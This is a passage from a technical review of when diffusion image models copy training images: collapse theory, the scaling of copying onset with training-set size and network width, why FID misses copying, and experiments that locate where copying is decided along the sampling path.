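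In a diffusion model, each training image can be treated as a state of a physical system, with half its squared distance from x as its energy and σ² as the temperature. Lowering the noise cools the system, and collapse occurs when the system condenses onto the nearest image.

The average of Z_rest comes almost entirely from images at a distance of σ√d from x, which is also the distance from x to its true source. Images farther away are more numerous but each contributes too little, and closer ones are too rare. The ratio N/(1 + s²/σ²)^(d/2) is therefore the average number of other images as close to x as its source. While this number is large, the count varies little from one training set to another and the average of Z_rest is reliable. Once it drops below 1, a typical training set contains no such image, and the average is no longer reliable. This happens at the same noise level at which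 image 1 takes over, so the formula for σ_C still holds.

With 50,000 images, 3,072 dimensions and s = 0.5, about 1,100 other training images are expected to be as close to the noisy image as its original at σ = 10. The expected number falls to about 20 at σ = 7, 0.01 at σ = 5 and two in a million at σ = 4.

The argument assumes that the distances behave like independent random draws. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the same assumption explicitly and reaches the same conclusion. The pixel values don't have to be continuous. In *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models*, Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026) found that collapse is also a condensation of this kind for data made of +1s and −1s, with noise that flips entries at random.

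### What the formula gives for images

For CIFAR-sized images, with d = 3,072 and s = 0.5, collapse happens at σ = 7.4 with 1,000 training images, at 5.9 with 50,000, and at 4.3 with a billion. At all of these noise levels, the picture looks like pure static. Lowering the collapse point to σ = 0.1, where the noise is only a faint grain, would take (1 + 25)^1536 images, or roughly 10^2173.

When ln N is much smaller than d, as it always is for pictures, the formula simplifies to

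σ_C ≈ s √(d/(2 ln N))

The noise level at which collapse begins, σ_C, grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so doubling the width and height of the images doubles it. It shrinks only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of images, N, so halving σ_C requires raising N to the fourth power. Biroli and colleagues call this a curse of dimensionality, because the exact solution avoids copying only if the number of images is exponential in the dimension. The formula predicts more copying at higher resolution, yet trained networks copy more at low resolution, so it can't fully explain what networks do.

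The simplified form also shows that the order of the stages is less certain than the theory's limit suggests. In that limit, the number of images grows exponentially with d, so σ_C stays fixed while √Λ grows with √d, and speciation always comes long before collapse. With an ordinary dataset, both noise levels grow with √d. If the two class averages lie a distance μ on either side of the centre in every pixel value, speciation comes at about μ√d, which is (μ/s)√(2 ln N) times σ_C. For 50,000 images this factor is 4.7μ/s. A path therefore picks its class well before it collapses if μ is as large as s. But if μ is only a fifth of s, the two events merge, and the middle stage, where the exact solution generates new images, disappears.

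### Images that vary in fewer directions

Real photographs don't fill all 3,072 directions evenly. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a few broad patterns of light and colour hold much of the variance. If the standard deviation is sᵢ in direction i, the calculation goes through as before, and collapse comes at the σ for which

ln N = ½ Σᵢ ln(1 + sᵢ²/σ²)

Concentrating the same total variance in fewer directions makes the right-hand side smaller because, with the logarithm, extra variance adds little in a direction that is already far stronger than the noise. The noise then has to fall further before the sum reaches ln N.

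The table keeps the total variance of the CIFAR-sized example, 768, and spreads it evenly over fewer and fewer directions.

| Directions of variation | Standard deviation in each | σ_C with 1,000 images | σ_C with 50,000 images | Images needed for σ_C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 10^2173 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 10^144 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 3 × 10^19 |
| 5 | 12.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 3 × 10^10 |

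An ordinary dataset collapses at nearly the same noise level whether its images vary in 3,072 directions or 100. While the noise is stronger than the variation in each direction, that level depends only on the total variance, which the table holds fixed. The number of directions starts to matter when it is comparable to ln N, which is about 11 for 50,000 images. It has a larger effect on how much extra data lowers σ_C. With k directions, σ_C eventually shrinks like N^(−1/k), so for data with five directions a large web collection would be enough to lower σ_C to the level of a faint grain.

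### A criterion that needs no formula for the data

Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, so Biroli and colleagues also give a version of the result that compares volumes and does not need that distribution.

At low noise, the noisy versions of each training image fill a small region of their own. In high dimension, the volume that a distribution effectively fills is e^S, where S is its entropy, and for Gaussian noise of level σ the entropy is (d/2)(1 + ln 2πσ²). As long as the N regions don't overlap, their total volume is N times that of one. The noisy versions of the whole population fill a single larger region, of volume e^S(σ). At low noise the small regions cover only specks of the large one, with gaps in between. As the noise rises they swell, and collapse is the point at which they are just big enough to cover the whole region:

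ln N = S(σ) − (d/2)(1 + ln 2πσ²)

The right-hand side is the mutual information between a clean image and its noisy version, which measures how much information the noisy image contains about the clean one. Identifying one image out of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so the exact solution collapses at the noise level where a noisy image contains 15.6 bits about which image it came from. For Gaussian data, this condition gives the formulas above.

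The criterion also makes the Gaussian formula an upper limit on the noise level at which collapse occurs. Among all distributions with given variances and correlations, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, and spreading the variance evenly over all directions raises the entropy further. Noisy versions of real images with the same total variance therefore carry less information about their source at every noise level, so real images collapse at a lower noise level. For CIFAR-10, the limit is about σ = 5.9. Bertrand and colleagues found the takeover practically complete at σ = 4, so the real dataset probably collapses between σ = 4 and σ = 6.

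To apply the criterion to a real dataset, Biroli and colleagues replace the unknown S(σ) with the entropy of the blurred training set. They draw several hundred thousand noisy training images and average the logarithm of the mixture density at each. What they plot is the left-hand side minus the right-hand side, divided by d, which they call the excess entropy. Writing out the mixture density shows that it is a familiar quantity:

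excess entropy = −(1/d) × average of ln w₁

Here w₁ is the weight that the exact denoiser gives to the training image the noisy image was made from. The excess entropy is (ln N)/d when all weights are equal and zero when w₁ = 1. The predicted collapse occurs at the highest noise level where the excess entropy is zero.

### Tests with trained networks

Biroli and colleagues tested this prediction using networks trained on images of lesser pandas and seashores from ImageNet, and of churches and conference rooms from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs.

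| Dataset | Image size | Dimensions | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, small | 16 × 16 | 768 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet, larger | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 2,000 |
| LSUN | 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 200 |

The networks had 25.7 million parameters and trained for 350,000 steps without data augmentation. Biroli and colleagues explain that they kept the training sets tiny because, with more images, the network could not reproduce the abrupt changes of the exact score at low noise, and there would be no collapse to observe. When they trained the LSUN network on 40,000 images instead of 200, it generated new pictures.

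They measured the collapse in two ways. First, they cloned paths again and checked whether both copies ended on the same training image. This almost never happened for clones made early, at high noise, but always happened for clones made late, and the changeover marks the collapse. The second method uses no clones. At every step of sampling, they recorded which training image was nearest to the current noisy image. The nearest image keeps changing at high noise and then stops, and they took the last change as the moment of collapse for that path. For LSUN they did this for 4,000 generated images.

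On all three datasets, the average time of the last change falls where about 60% of clone pairs end on the same image. The excess entropy reaches zero at about the same time. It is computed from the training images alone, without a network, so its agreement with the sampling paths means that these networks followed the exact weights closely enough to commit to an image when the formula predicts. The test covers only networks that copy nearly everything, so it confirms when a copying network commits to an image but does not show which networks copy.

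### Isolated images are copied most

The formulas so far give one collapse level for the whole dataset, but some images have more near neighbours than others. In CIFAR-10, a plain blue sky with a small aeroplane has many, while a brightly painted truck may have none. The number of training images about as close to the noisy image as the nearest one therefore depends on where the noisy image is.

Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, turn this into a criterion for a single point x. They consider a ball around x with a radius set by the noise level. If an image from the population falls inside the ball with probability p(x), the ball contains on average N·p(x) of the N training images.

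- If N·p(x) is large, many images contribute to the score at x, and the exact solution interpolates between them.
- If N·p(x) is small, the ball is probably empty, and any training image that does lie nearby stands alone and attracts the path.

With 50,000 images and p(x) of one in 10,000, the ball holds five images on average and is empty less than 1% of the time. With p(x) of one in a million, it is empty 95% of the time. Merger and Goldt prove that this change is sharp in high dimension. The blurred training set matches the population at x if N·p(x) grows exponentially with the dimension, and assigns x no density if N·p(x) shrinks exponentially. Their proof uses a simplified kind of noise that spreads each image evenly over a ball. They argue that Gaussian noise behaves similarly, since in high dimension both put nearly all their mass at one distance from the centre.

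So the same model can copy training images in one region and generate new ones in another. As the number of training images N grows, copying should disappear from crowded regions first and last longest around isolated images.

Their experiments test this on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels in greyscale. For CIFAR-10, they trained each network for a million steps on a subset of between 1,000 and about 20,000 images, then generated 4,000 images from each network. They measured how isolated a training image is by its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. They then assigned every generated image to its nearest training image and recorded how much closer it was to that image than to the second-nearest, and whether it was a copy by the one-third rule. For comparison, they did the same with real photographs that were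 not in the training set.

Generated images near isolated training images were far closer to one training image than to any other, and more of them were copies. Those in crowded regions lay between several training images. The curve was nearly flat for the unseen photographs, so the geometry of the dataset alone does not produce the pattern. With larger training sets, copying was less common and depended less on isolation. The trend was the same for other copy thresholds and other neighbour counts between 5 and 50.

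The networks also copied groups of similar images less than groups of varied ones. Aeroplanes and ships, whose backgrounds are mostly blue, are more alike than cars and trucks, and were copied less. In a half-and-half mixture of CIFAR-10 photographs and handwritten digits from MNIST, the digits are much more alike than the photographs, and the networks copied them less. On CelebA, portraits with hats were more varied than those without, and were copied more often.

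Two features of the design may make the effect look larger or cleaner than it is. First, an isolated image is by definition far from the other training images, so an imprecise copy of it can pass the one-third rule when an equally imprecise copy of a crowded image fails. The unseen photographs do not control for this, because they are not near-copies of anything. Second, only about 5% of the CelebA portraits include a hat, so these images are scarce as well as varied. Scarcity has no effect in the theory in infinite dimension, but a factor of 20 in the number of images is not negligible in a training set of 20,000.

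Merger and Goldt note that their theory predicts an abrupt change, whereas the measured copying rises gradually as images become more isolated. They suspect that this is because real images have finite dimension. They also did not estimate p(x), so the experiments support the predicted direction of the effect but not the predicted threshold. The theory uses pixel distance, but a network may in effect use another measure of similarity, under which different images would be isolated.

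### Losing directions one at a time

If photographs lie on a smooth surface with k dimensions, far fewer than there are pixels, k replaces d in the formulas. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (2025) confirms this for speciation when the surface is flat, and again uses the random energy model to find the collapse time for general surfaces.

The low dimension k also helps Lyu and colleagues get new images from the exact solution by stopping early. Collapse comes at a noise level proportional to N^(−1/k), and they stop at one proportional to N^(−1/(k+4)), which is always higher for a large dataset. The distance between their samples and the true distribution shrinks like N^(−2/(k+4)), compared with N^(−1/k) for the training set itself. Neither rate depends on the number of pixels, and with k = 10 and 50,000 images the two factors are 0.21 and 0.34, before constants.

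When the images lie on a surface, collapse can happen in stages. Achilli, Ventura and colleagues (2024) propose in *Losing dimensions* that a model loses, one by one, the directions in which it can vary an image, and copies training images exactly only at the last stage. They measure this from the slope of the learned score, which at low noise is small only in directions where the image can vary freely. The number of these directions gives the dimension of the surface the network has learned, which is zero if the network has memorised its images perfectly.

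They applied the count to networks trained on five image collections, including CIFAR-10 and LSUN churches, with 38 training set sizes for each, from two images to the full set. The number of free directions was stable with 10,000 images or more, fell smoothly between about 10,000 and 1,000, and was close to zero with fewer. Around the middle of the range where it fell, generated pictures looked foggy and washed out, and they regained their full colours once the networks just returned training images. This fogginess did not clearly appear in pictures of faces.

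Their theory predicts which directions go first. In the version for Gaussian data, the score at a point x comes to depend on only a few training images at a noise level of about

σ_c(x)⁴ = (½ Σᵢ sᵢ⁴ + Σᵢ xᵢ² sᵢ²) / (2 ln N)

The second sum is larger when x is displaced along a direction with a large spread sᵢ. The score therefore freezes in those directions first, even though they are also the first that a network learns. The same N images are spread over a longer distance along such a direction, so the gaps between them are wider and the noise falls below the width of the gaps sooner.

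Achilli and colleagues generated points in 30 dimensions that varied in only seven directions, two with variance 1 and five with variance 0.3. As the noise fell, the number of free directions rose from two to seven when the five weaker ones emerged from the noise, then dropped to five when the score froze along the two strong ones. Their formula, the exact empirical score of 1,000 points and a network trained on 500 points all gave this sequence. With the true score, the number would have stayed at seven.

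The evidence from real images is weaker than that from the artificial example. Achilli and colleagues measured the slope around a single point, the uniform grey image with every pixel value at 0, which may be far from the photographs that the networks generate. A smooth decline would also appear if networks trained on a few thousand images fitted the empirical score incompletely. The measurements were also made at a fixed point rather than along a sampling path, and Achilli and colleagues note that their method permits no rigorous conclusions about how sampling proceeds.

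## When a trained network copies: amount of data, network size and training time

The exact solution copies any training set of realistic size, but a trained network copies only to the extent that it approximates that solution. How closely it does so depends mostly on the number of training images, the size of the network and the training time.

### How many images a network can copy

Gu and colleagues measure this by a threshold, the largest training set for which at least 90% of the images a network generates are copies. They estimated it by training a network on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, then interpolating between the largest subset that gave more than 90% copies and the smallest that gave fewer.

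With the standard training recipe, networks trained on 20,000 or 10,000 images produced almost no copies, but a noticeable share of the images generated by networks trained on 5,000 or 2,000 were copies. Longer training increased copying. After ten times the usual number of passes through the data, the threshold was about 1,000 images, but a network trained on 5,000 still failed to reproduce many of its training images.

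The variety of the images had little effect on the threshold. It was slightly lower for subsets drawn from more classes, and nearly the same for five classes as for ten. Mixing ImageNet dogs, which come in 123 kinds, into the CIFAR-10 dog class also lowered it only slightly.

Widening the network raised the threshold far more than deepening it. Increasing the number of channels, the parallel feature maps in each layer, from 128 to 320 lifted the threshold from about 1,000 images to about 5,000. Adding depth raised the threshold up to six blocks per resolution and then lowered it. A network with twelve blocks had 138 million parameters and a threshold between 1,000 and 2,000 images, whereas the widest network had 219 million parameters and a threshold of 5,000. Parameter count alone therefore does not determine how much a network copies. The way the network receives the noise level as an input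 also made a clear difference.

### Why networks copy small images more

Gu and colleagues also shrank the CIFAR-10 images and trained the same network on them. The threshold rose to slightly over 4,000 images at 16 × 16 pixels and to about 8,000 at 8 × 8. At 8 × 8, more than 60% of the generated images were copies even with 16,000 training images.

Small images are easier for a network to copy because it has to reproduce every pixel value from its weights, and small images have fewer pixels. The collapse formula seems to imply the opposite, since σ_C grows with the dimension. But σ_C describes the exact solution, which copies at every resolution, and the formula doesn't account for how hard that solution is for a network to learn.

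| Image size | Numbers per image | Largest set still 90% copied | Numbers in that set | σ_C for that set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | about 1,000 images | 3.1 million | 7.4 |
| 16 × 16 | 768 | about 4,000 images | 3.1 million | 3.4 |
| 8 × 8 | 192 | about 8,000 images | 1.5 million | 1.6 |

The last column uses the Gaussian formula with a pixel standard deviation of 0.5. At 16 × 16 the network copied four times as many images as at 32 × 32, each with a quarter as many numbers, so the total count of numbers copied stayed the same. At 8 × 8 that total halved. A plausible reason is that neighbouring pixels in a larger picture are partly redundant, so each number in a tiny picture carries more information. Three points are too few to establish a rule, but they fit a network with limited capacity for storing images better than they fit any effect of collapse.

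### Good images first, copies later

The same network copies more the longer it trains, so its fixed capacity cannot be the whole explanation. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) followed networks through training to see when copying begins. They used greyscale CelebA portraits at 32 × 32 pixels, with training sets of 128 to 32,768 images. The network was a 4-million-parameter U-Net, a common design that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again. Each training step updated the weights using up to 512 images. Most runs lasted at least 2 million steps, and the one on 32,768 images lasted 11 million.

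At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 images, counted the copies by the one-third rule and measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To compute FID, generated and real images are passed through a network trained to recognise objects. FID is the distance between the two sets of outputs, each summarised by its mean and covariance, and a lower value means better quality.

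FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training images n. Copies appeared later, at around 300n steps. With 1,024 training images, the network produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47% of its output was copies at 1.62 million steps.

Bonnaire and colleagues call the first time τ_gen and the second τ_mem. The network makes good new images between these two times, and this window widens in proportion to the size of the training set. Based on the two numbers above, the window first appears at roughly 330 training images. With fewer, the network starts to copy before its images are good.

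At low noise, the losses on training images and on images held out of training were indistinguishable at first. Then the training loss kept falling while the held-out loss rose. This split also came at a time proportional to n, but always some way before the first copies. A network has to fit the empirical score quite closely before its sampling paths end on training images.

### Why more data delays copying

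At low noise, the empirical score consists of a smooth part, close to the true score, and sharp spikes that point toward individual training images. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before jagged ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. Bonnaire and colleagues argue that the network therefore fits the smooth part first and stays near it for a long time before fitting the spikes.

The exact calculation uses a random-features network, which has two layers. The first multiplies the noisy image by fixed random numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to produce p features. Training adjusts only the second layer, which combines the features into a score. The training data are Gaussian with d dimensions, and the noise level is fixed.

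Because only the second layer changes, training is a linear problem that splits into p independent directions. In each direction the error shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by an eigenvalue of the matrix that records how the features vary together over the noisy training images. When p is much larger than n, and n much larger than d, the directions fall into three groups:

- In d directions the eigenvalues are large, and the learning speed does not depend on n. Learning them lowers the training loss and the held-out loss together.
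- In n directions, one for each training image, the eigenvalues are proportional to p/n, and the time to learn them grows in proportion to n. Learning them lowers the training loss and raises the held-out loss.
- The remaining directions affect neither loss.

The theory gives both timescales and a limit on memorisation. A network with fewer features than training images (p < n) cannot memorise them however long it trains. Bonnaire and colleagues expect real networks to have such a limit too, at a number of images that depends on the architecture and the data. The theory predicts when the network begins to fit the spikes, but it covers only the losses and does not model sampling, so it cannot predict what share of the network's output is copies.

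Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, reached the same law independently with a more general argument. They treat the network as a kernel method, an approximation that holds for very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. For each training image, they define a small function, which they call a scorelet, that is zero except near the image and there points inward, like a single spike of the empirical score. They then calculate how fast gradient descent can learn it and obtain

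τ_mem ≳ n/σ^ν

where ν depends on how smooth the kernel is. It is 1 for the kernel of a standard network and 2 for random features, so halving the noise level at least doubles the time in one case and quadruples it in the other. The factor n appears because the loss is an average over the training images, so the spike at any one image carries only 1/n of the weight. Every image contributes to the shared structure, which therefore learns at the same speed however many there are.

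### Whether repetition explains it

A simpler explanation of the 300n rule might be that the network has to train on an image about 154,000 times before it can copy it. With 512 images in a batch, 300n steps use each image about that many times, whatever n is.

Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using the whole training set in every step, so that after a given number of steps each image had appeared equally often in small and large sets. The number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to n, so a network trained on 512 portraits had to be shown each one about four times as often as a network trained on 128. The portrait test covered only that range. The same proportionality held with full batches on artificial data, a mixture of two Gaussians in eight dimensions, for up to 4,096 points. Favero and colleagues also report that copying begins after the same number of steps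 with small batches as with full ones.

The 1/n weight accounts for this. The average pull towards a given image is the same per step for any batch size, because a small batch rarely contains the image but gives it a large share of the update, while a full batch always contains it but gives it a tiny share.

On CIFAR-10, however, *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) found that the number of steps before onset fell in inverse proportion to the batch size, for batches of 16 to 128 images. This suggests that onset depends on the number of images the network has processed. The experiments differ in several ways, including Marion and Wu's use of small batches and of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Small batches give noisy updates, so enlarging them may speed up learning until noise no longer limits it. Nobody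 has tested whether this reconciles the results. The proportionality to n holds in all these experiments, but whether to count training time in steps or in images processed is unsettled.

### Where the slow part comes from

*First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) isolates another kind of repetition, in which the network sees each training image with m different draws of noise. With m = 1, training is ordinary regression with noisy targets, and the spectrum that governs the learning speed has only the group of large eigenvalues, which belong to the shared structure of the data. With m above 1, the noisy versions form a cluster around each image, and a second group of much smaller eigenvalues appears, whose directions correspond to the differences between noise draws on the same image. So a network can learn image-specific spikes only because it sees each image under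 several draws of noise, but the number of steps this takes depends on n.

In their kernel model, the network learns the shared structure in stages, from simple statistics such as the covariance to more complex ones. Each stage needs far more data and more time than the one before. Learning the image-specific part takes time proportional to n/d, and when there is enough data for a given stage, this is always longer than that stage takes.

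They checked this on CelebA with the kernel of a convolutional network, keeping only its r strongest directions and generating images from the result. Images became good at about the same r for every training set size n, but copying began at an r proportional to n. With all directions kept, every path ended at a training image. These paths started from noise that had been paired with particular images in training, which makes copying more likely than starting from fresh noise.

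A second test used a U-Net trained on 256 portraits, with eight fixed noise draws for each. When Urfin and colleagues added a penalty that damps only the slow directions, the network made no copies in 10,000 steps, whereas about half of its output was copies without the penalty. The held-out loss was no worse with the penalty. This is the most direct evidence that the slow directions cause copying, although the test is small and real training draws fresh noise at every step.

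### The same order in larger networks

Favero and colleagues trained a U-Net with about 500 million parameters, over a hundred times as many as in the CelebA experiments, on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. The network could easily have memorised all of them, but it generated new images before it began copying, and the number of training steps before copying began grew roughly in proportion to the number of images. After 262,144 steps, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for the smaller ones. When training was stopped at the onset of copying, the network trained on 16,384 images made no copies and had an FID of 5.4. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 8,192 captioned images, and in a diffusion model for text.

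They also trained two networks on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 CelebA portraits and gave both the same starting noise. Until memorisation began, the two networks produced nearly identical faces. Their outputs then drifted apart, each towards its own training set. The networks had therefore learned features of the population of portraits before they came to depend on particular ones.

When data are scarce, stopping training early to avoid copying can leave a network that produces flawed output. Favero and colleagues trained networks on strings from an artificial grammar, so they could check every output. Learning all the rules of one such grammar takes about 4,096 strings. With fewer, the network produced valid strings only after it had started copying, and stopping earlier would have given original strings that break the rules. Networks trained on 2,048 portraits have a milder version of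 this problem, as their early images are often inconsistent.

### Network size

Bonnaire and colleagues tested only three U-Net widths, which gave networks of 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. The training time needed to produce good images and the time until copying began both shrank in inverse proportion to the width. Because both times shrink by the same factor, the smallest training set that leaves a gap between them stays about the same.

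Other work looks for a limit on how much a network can copy. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) analyses mixtures of Gaussians. According to *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (Pai, Stančević and colleagues, 2026), the critical number of training points in that simplified setting grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

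Pai and colleagues measured such a threshold on ImageNet, with networks of 6.7 to 83 million parameters and training sets of 10 to 100,000 images. For each combination they trained four networks on different random subsets and estimated how much information a generated image carries about which network made it. This is high if the networks copy and low if they have all learned the same distribution. From this they derived a critical training set size for each network, which was larger for larger networks. Nearly all generated images were copies when the training set was well below the critical size, about half were at a quarter of it, and none were just above it. A formula fitted to only the three smaller networks correctly predicted that the largest, trained on 250,000 images, would make no copies. It also predicted that network's FID to within 15%.

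Because they varied network size and data but not training time, their experiment does not show whether a network is unable to copy 100,000 images or would just need much longer to do so. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that both effects contribute. They trained for the same number of passes over every training set, so at a fixed batch size, a set five times as large received five times as many steps. If the onset of copying grows in proportion to n and nothing else changes, the networks trained on 1,000 and 5,000 images were at the same stage relative to their onsets. Yet the first copied more than 90% of the time and the second much less, so extra data must also slow copying once it has begun, or limit how much occurs.

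### Learning rate

Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taking a Big Step* that a large learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can prevent copying altogether. Near a minimum of the loss with curvature λ, a step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is above 2, the error grows with every step and training cannot settle there. The loss usually has very high curvature around the exact solution, so a large enough learning rate keeps the network away from it.

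The argument describes where training can end, but practical training stops well before that. In Marion and Wu's experiments, raising the learning rate improved the images during training, long before any final state. It delayed copying only when time was measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. A larger rate sped up the approach to copying, but by less than in proportion to the rate.

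### What the CIFAR-10 sweeps add

Marion and Wu trained U-Nets on CIFAR-10 with Adam, varying four settings one at a time. They measured onset as the moment the held-out loss separates from the training loss. They counted a generated image as a copy if its SSCD similarity to a training image was above 0.6, instead of using the one-third rule.

| Setting | Range | Effect on the onset of copying | Effect on the best images before onset |
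|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,048 to 16,384 | later, in proportion | better |
| Parameters | 3 million to 201 million | sooner | better |
| Batch size | 16 to 128 | sooner, in inverse proportion | worse |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.0004 | less speed-up than the rate would suggest | better |

More data and a bigger network both improve the images, but more data delays copying while a bigger network makes it start earlier. Marion and Wu take this as evidence that no single ratio of network size to data can explain when a network copies. Once copying began, it also increased more slowly with larger training sets, which fits the comparison of Gu and colleagues' networks.

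They also show that FID, the most widely used measure of image quality, does not reveal copying. Suppose a model outputs randomly chosen training images and nothing else. Its output has nearly the same statistics as the training set, so its FID is close to perfect. Comparing against held-out images instead doesn't help. For any distance that obeys the triangle inequality,

|distance to training images − distance to held-out images| ≤ distance between the two sets

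and the two sets, both drawn from the same population, are close together. The gap between the two scores is therefore small whether the model copies or not. Marion and Wu saw almost no gap throughout training.

FID can rise or fall for reasons connected with copying, but a good FID is compatible with either copying or producing new images. In Favero and colleagues' run on 16,384 images, FID was lowest when copying began and then worsened. They measured it against all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a model that repeats 16,384 of them covers less variety. In Pai and colleagues' runs, FID improved with more data while the networks were still copying, since a larger set of copies represents the population better. It worsened just after copying stopped, when the generated images were new but blurred, and then improved again.

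Marion and Wu also found that, in their runs, the distance between generated and real images (FID) fell, rose and fell again during training, for both training and held-out images. They could not explain this pattern, and it did not occur in similar experiments on ImageNet. Anyone who stops training when FID first worsens could stop too early.

### Is the question settled?

Marion and Wu argue that the question of why large models do not copy is "largely resolved". The number of training steps before copying starts grows in proportion to the training set, so for a large set no training run would last long enough to reach it. They want researchers to study what networks learn before that point. The arithmetic supports them, since at 300 steps per image, a model trained on a billion images would start copying only after 300 billion steps. A wider network would start sooner, but their conclusion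 would hold even if the predicted onset were off by a factor of a thousand.

A single onset time for the whole training set describes the typical image but hides differences between images, and Stable Diffusion does copy some of them. Merger and Goldt found that networks copy isolated images first. The scorelet argument implies that an image which occurs k times in the training set carries k times the weight and should be learned about k times sooner. The onset also depends on more than the amount of data. When Gu and colleagues attached random labels to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the share of copies rose from zero to more than 65%.

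It is also hard in practice to tell when to stop training. The natural signal is the held-out loss, which rises when a network begins to overfit. But *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Garnier-Brun and colleagues, 2026) and *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Verma, Dileep and colleagues, 2026) both report that generated images drift towards the training set while the held-out loss is still improving. Urfin and colleagues cite this work as a sign that early stopping may not be enough.

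Verma and colleagues ran experiments relevant to whether a network can memorise images without copying them in its output. They looked for the basins that the exact solution forms around training images by placing points on a small sphere around an image with a trace of noise and measuring how directly the learned score at those points aimed inwards. The measure is 0 if the score has no tendency to point inwards and −1 if it points straight at the centre from every point. They tracked it for training images and held-out images as networks trained on CelebA portraits.

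With 1,024 training portraits, the held-out loss reached its minimum after 45,000 steps. Until then, the score looked the same around training images and held-out ones. By 65,000 steps it pointed clearly more inward around the training images. The first copy appeared at 90,000 steps, and copies did not exceed 1% of the output until 155,000. Across sets of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 portraits, these times grew in proportion to the number of images. The first copies appeared after about 90 steps per image, compared with the 300 that Bonnaire and colleagues found on the same kind of data, so the constant of proportionality depends on the training recipe.

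Between 65,000 and 90,000 steps, the network has basins around its training images but doesn't generate those images, because paths that start from pure noise seldom reach the basins. Such a network may hold, in Cooper and Grimmelmann's sense, images that it does not produce. Verma and colleagues recovered training images from CelebA and CIFAR-10 networks whose ordinary output contained no copies, so the basins can hold real images.

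A basin doesn't prove that the network has memorised an image, though. Early in training, many of the stable states the authors found matched no training image. Some were stripes or nearly uniform colour, and they became rare as training went on. The authors don't know how these states arise.

Their finding weakens the case for early stopping as a privacy safeguard more than it weakens Marion and Wu's explanation. The basins also take longer to form with larger training sets, so a model whose training stops long before copying begins should not have them around ordinary images. In the CelebA run, they appeared about three quarters of the way to the first copy, so a developer who trains on a small set and stops at the last checkpoint without copies may release a network that already stores some of its training images.

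## The noise levels at which copying is decided

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that whether a trained network copies a training image is determined at noise levels where the picture is still mostly static. This is earlier in sampling than one would expect from the exact solution, which just returns the nearest training image at very low noise.

### Copying at a single noise level

In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared three denoisers for CIFAR-10. Two are networks of the Karras design, one trained on all 50,000 images and the other on the first 1,000. The third is the exact denoiser for the same 1,000 images, computed by formula. In 256 samples from pure noise, the 50,000-image network produced no copies, while 92.2% of the 1,000-image network's samples were copies.

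Dodson and colleagues also measured a copying rate at each noise level, because the rate for finished samples cannot be used to tell where on the path the copying arose. They took photographs that were not in any training set, added noise of level σ, ran the denoiser once, and applied the one-third rule to the output. Since the input photographs are new, any match between an output and a training photograph must come from the denoiser.

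The exact formula copied more often as the noise fell, and almost always below σ = 0.3. The 1,000-image network copied only between about σ = 0.6 and σ = 12, and its rate peaked at about 26% between σ = 1.1 and σ = 5.3. The 50,000-image network did not copy at any noise level.

So a network that copies training images in nine samples out of ten behaves very differently from the exact formula at low noise. Given a slightly noisy photograph from outside the training set, the network removes the noise, whereas the formula would return the closest training image, however different it looks from the photograph.

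The peak of 26% is well below 92.2% because the two rates measure different things. The single-level test starts from an unseen photograph each time. On a sampling path, the network works on its own earlier output, so each step in the middle band brings the image a little closer to a training image and strengthens the pull towards it at the next step.

### Swapping networks partway down

Dodson and colleagues built hybrid samplers to find out which noise levels matter for finished samples. In each hybrid, one network runs most of the path and the other takes over for one band of noise levels. They tried each network in both roles, with 256 samples for each combination.

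| Band handed to the other network | Copies when the 1,000-image network runs the rest | Copies when the 50,000-image network runs the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| σ above 8.4 | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| σ from 0.14 to 8.4 | 0.0% | 92.2% |
| σ below 0.14 | 91.0% | 0.0% |

The network used at the middle noise levels determines whether the sample is a copy. The differences between 91.0%, 92.2% and 93.0% amount to a few images and are well within what chance would produce.

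Swapping the networks at low noise has no effect because the picture has already formed by then. At σ = 0.14, the image on a copying path is a training photograph with visible grain. The 50,000-image network removes the grain as it would from any photograph, so it completes the copy even though it has not memorised anything. When the swap goes the other way, the 1,000-image network receives a new picture with some grain, and the result is still new.

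The middle band is wide, covering eight of the Karras sampler's 18 steps, at noise levels 8.4, 5.3, 3.3, 1.9, 1.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.14. When Dodson and colleagues swapped only the four levels from 5.3 to 1.1, the effect was partial. The appendix gives slightly different limits for the band, 0.06 to 5.3, so its edges are uncertain by about one step. The experiment rules out both ends of the path, but it doesn't single out one noise level in between.

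### Where training reaches unseen images

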